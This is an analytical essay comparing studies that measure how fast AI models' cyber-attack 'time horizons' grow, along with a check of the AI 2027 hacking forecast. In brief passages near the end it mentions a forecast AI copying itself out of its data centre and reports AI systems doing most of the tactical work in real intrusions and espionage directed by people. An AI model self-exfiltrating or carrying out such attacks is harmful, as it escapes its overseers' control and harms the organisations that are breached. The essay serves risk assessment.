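If every human time in a study is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that changes with task length behaves differently. Suppose that, for some constants b and c, the correct times follow

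correct time = c × (recorded time)^b

Each doubling of the recorded horizon is then b doublings of the correct one, so the correct doubling time is the published one divided by b. If b is 1, the error is a constant factor. True growth is faster than published if b is above 1, meaning the study understated long tasks more than short ones, and slower if b is below 1.

Lyptus lengthened Peters's human times by a much larger factor for short tasks than for long ones, so b is well below 1. A line fitted to the logarithms of the longest times in the five datasets that both studies used has a slope of b = 0.56. With that value, Peters's doubling time of 5 months would become 8.9 months. Without Cybench, where Lyptus may have dropped the slowest tasks, b is 0.66 and the doubling time would be 7.6 months.

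This calculation is rough because the longest task may differ between the two studies' datasets. But it accounts for most of the difference between doubling times of 5 and 9.8 months without any change in how well a model performed. Lyptus could consult professionals, so its task times are more trustworthy, especially for the short commands.

### A horizon of three hundredths of a second

Peters dates GPT-2 to 5 November 2019, 67 months before Gemini 2.5 Pro. Doubling every five months over that period gives 13.4 doublings, a factor of about 10,800. Dividing six minutes by 10,800 gives 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than the half second that the study's shortest task takes.

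GPT-2's own point could lie above the line, but not by much. Peters's chart reports an R² of 0.94, where

R² = 1 − (squared distances of the points from the line / squared distances from their average)

With his seven release dates and a five-month doubling time, an R² that high means GPT-2 can be at most about 2.5 doublings above the line. This assumes that he fitted the line to the logarithms of the horizons, as is usual, and that it passes through six minutes in June 2025. GPT-2's horizon would then be at most just under 0.2 seconds. That is shorter than any task GPT-2 attempted, so the number must have been extrapolated from a logistic curve fitted to the results of a model that failed most of even the easiest tasks.

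The Decoder reports Lyptus's figure as 30 seconds, about 900 times as long. This falls within the range of Lyptus's shortest dataset, so it depends much less on extrapolation.

This one model has a large effect on the long trend, so any cyber trend measured from 2019 depends heavily on how long a person takes to type a short command. A line from 30 seconds in November 2019 to 3.1 hours in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 8.8 months. Starting the same line at 0.03 seconds gives 4.1 months.

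### Which models count as leading

Peters left o4-mini out of his trend, although it had the longest horizon he measured. Its lead was slight, so the omission hardly affects the trend.

The choice matters more at the top of the range. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a software economics paper that extrapolates METR's trend, follows METR's rule of omitting any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule is reasonable because METR's older suite could not measure such horizons reliably. But it removes strong models and keeps weaker ones released in the same months, which bends the end of the trend line downwards. A trend fitted this way could miss an acceleration because the rule excludes the models responsible for it.

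So far the effect looks modest. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software trend, the doubling time only fell from 4.2 months to 4.0. One new model is a small part of any fit, so the estimated doubling time changes slowly even when the actual pace changes.

### Budgets and task mix

A fixed token budget makes growth look slower if newer models gain more from extra tokens, as AISI found in mid-2026. But token budgets can't explain much of the difference between Lyptus's and AISI's doubling times, because their caps of 2 and 2.5 million tokens are nearly the same. Peters's tight limits on tool calls probably lengthened his doubling time, so they don't explain why it is short.

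The task mix is harder to assess. Epoch AI found a problem that could affect the strongest models' results on CyberGym, one of the two sets of real vulnerabilities that Lyptus added. A model has to crash a program through one particular flaw, and the crash counts only if it doesn't happen in the version where developers fixed that flaw. The instructions don't make this clear, so a model can find a different crash and fail. About 5% of the descriptions are also too vague to identify the flaw. If Lyptus used the same instructions and grading, some failures on tasks of 2.8 to 6.5 hours don't reflect a lack of skill, and both the newest horizons and the growth rate are too low.

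Heavy training on capture-the-flag tasks would have the opposite effect, raising horizons on a suite full of them.

### Levels from different studies don't join up

Combining the studies into one longer history would make horizons appear to double every 1.6 months and grow about 170-fold a year. Peters's horizon was 6 minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus's was 3.1 hours in February 2026, which is a 31-fold increase, or 5 doublings in eight months.

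Neither study found anything close to this. If horizons grew at the recent rate Lyptus found, differences in measurement between the two studies account for a factor of nearly 12.

The kind of mistake behind the 170-fold figure can also produce an apparent decline. AISI put the horizon at more than an hour in mid-2025 and at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The first figure is for 50% success and the second for 80%, and between the two estimates AISI changed the human completion times it used. The drop is therefore not evidence that models became worse at hacking.

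A valid trend needs old and new models tested on the same tasks, with the same human times, threshold and budget.

### Which models beat the trends

*The Customer Is the Builder* tests its software trend by fitting it only to models released before a certain date and checking the predictions against later models. The cyber trends have been tested in a similar but less formal way, and nearly all the errors have been in the same direction.

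Peters's trend predicted a horizon of about 13 minutes for November 2025. That month, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on the first attempt. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 13-minute horizon would reach 82% only on tasks that take a little over two minutes, which is about the length of the easiest task in Cybench. Opus 4.5 was therefore well above the trend, although Anthropic ran it under more generous conditions than Peters could provide.

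Clark notes that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 also exceeded both of Lyptus's trend lines, but this is weaker evidence because Lyptus fitted the lines to data that included both models.

The best test came in April 2026, because AISI had already made its 4.7-month estimate in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far above the trend. The size of the gap is uncertain because both models had solved nearly all the tasks in the suite, but the calculation used for the open models' lag can also give a rough lead in months. On AISI's trend, the 80% horizon would have been about 40 minutes in April, and AISI later estimated about two hours for the best models under the usual cap. If the two-hour figure applies to Mythos Preview, that model was 1.6 doublings, or a little over seven months, ahead of the trend.

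Epoch AI reached a similar figure in June without using human completion times. On its index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's tasks and cyber ranges, so the two results are not fully independent. But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from other benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new tests of building working exploits that models had not yet saturated.

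### A single jump or a faster trend

In July, AISI called the two models' results some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. It is hard to tell whether they were a one-off or the start of faster growth.

After a single jump, later models would stay about seven months ahead of the old trend, whereas under a faster trend the lead would keep growing. The difference takes a long time to appear. If horizons doubled every three months from April onward, instead of every 4.7, the lead by December would be 11.5 months instead of 7, and horizons would be about twice as long as after a single jump. Both leads are within Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview alone.

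Part of the jump also happened between two versions of one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Someone who tested only the early version would have reported a much smaller jump. Plotting models by release date shows months of continuous training as a single step, whose size depends on when a company chooses to release.

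Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the family, was released in June and was only modestly better at cyber work. It finished 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Two months is too short to conclude much, but the small gain fits a one-time jump better than a sustained acceleration.

Models continued to improve. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. This rules out Mythos Preview being an outlier that later models failed to match. The result can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the range has no published human completion time and earlier models have no partial horizon on it. The evidence supports a jump in April followed by more growth, but nobody has measured the speed of that growth with a suitable set of tasks.

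### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines how AI might develop through the end of 2027. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) predicted how the "hacking horizon" would grow for the best internal model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The last column is calculated from the forecast horizons.

| Date | Forecast Cybench score | Forecast hacking horizon | Implied doubling time since the previous date |
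|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | about 2 weeks |

Dean's projected growth rates for 2025 and 2026 are close to what Peters and AISI later measured. The much faster growth in 2027 comes from the scenario's assumed speed-up of AI research, which rises from 2-fold in December 2026 to 1,000-fold a year later. Dean uses this assumption to extend the horizon beyond what Cybench covers, and no cyber data support that part of the curve.

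The hacking horizon is also defined differently, as the time T for which an AI can solve half of all real hacking tasks that take a top team of five professionals T, at no more than the team's cost. Dean considers real hacking tasks much harder than competition puzzles. He assumes that a team typically has to try about five approaches before one works, so he treats a perfect score on Cybench tasks of up to 25 hours as a hacking horizon of only 5 hours.

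The Cybench scores are the easiest part to check. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in November 2025, close to the forecast of 80% for December. Dean's forecast allowed ten submissions per task and an unreleased model, while Opus 4.5 was public and had one attempt, so the forecast was if anything too cautious. However, Anthropic used only a subset of the tasks. The forecast of 100% for December 2026 came true early, since Epoch AI considers Cybench essentially saturated by Mythos Preview, which appeared in April.

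The forecast of the horizon itself is much harder to score. Interpolating it gives a little over an hour for February 2026, when Lyptus measured 3.1 hours. But Lyptus's tasks were timed for one person. If five people could divide the work perfectly, 3.1 hours would become 37 minutes, and if they couldn't divide it at all, it would stay at 3.1 hours. Dividing by another five to account for the difficulty of real tasks lowers the bottom of that range to 7 minutes. The forecast falls within the range, but the range is so wide that many worse forecasts would too.

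Dean's cost-parity definition permits much larger budgets than Lyptus's 2 million tokens. Three hours of a professional's time costs about $300 at an assumed $100 an hour, whereas an average AISI run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10. Lyptus's own rerun showed how much a larger budget can add to the measured horizon.

The closest comparison for December 2026 is The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI thinks would take one expert about 20 hours. A team of five would need four hours if they divided the work perfectly. Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts by May, which would put it near the forecast level seven months early. But one undefended network is weak evidence for a claim about half of all hacking tasks.

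*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on its quantitative measures averaged roughly 65% of the predicted pace across many subjects. Judging by Cybench scores, cyber kept up with the scenario better than that average.

### What the trends leave out

All of these trends come from tests on targets that don't respond. The ranges AISI described in July also had no active defenders, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching even on Zero Energy. Time horizons could grow faster or slower against defenders who notice an intrusion and lock the attacker out.

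The tasks also stay the same from year to year so that a trend can be measured, while real software changes. Epoch AI found that after Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the rise came from heavy spending on the search, and attackers can no longer use the flaws once developers fix them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A model can therefore have a much longer horizon on an old set of vulnerabilities without finding many more in well-maintained code.

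Dean's forecast makes a similar allowance. The hacking horizon of the fictional Chinese company's AI in December 2027 would imply a 50% chance that the AI copies itself out of its data centre, but Dean lowers the chance to 10% because the scenario gives that data centre extreme security.

The trends measure models working alone, so they can also understate the danger. In August 2025, when Peters's estimate of the horizon was still six minutes, Anthropic reported that a criminal with little skill had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations. Peters also notes Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign disclosed that November. People chose the targets and handled what the model couldn't, so the attacks did not need a model that could complete a long task by itself.
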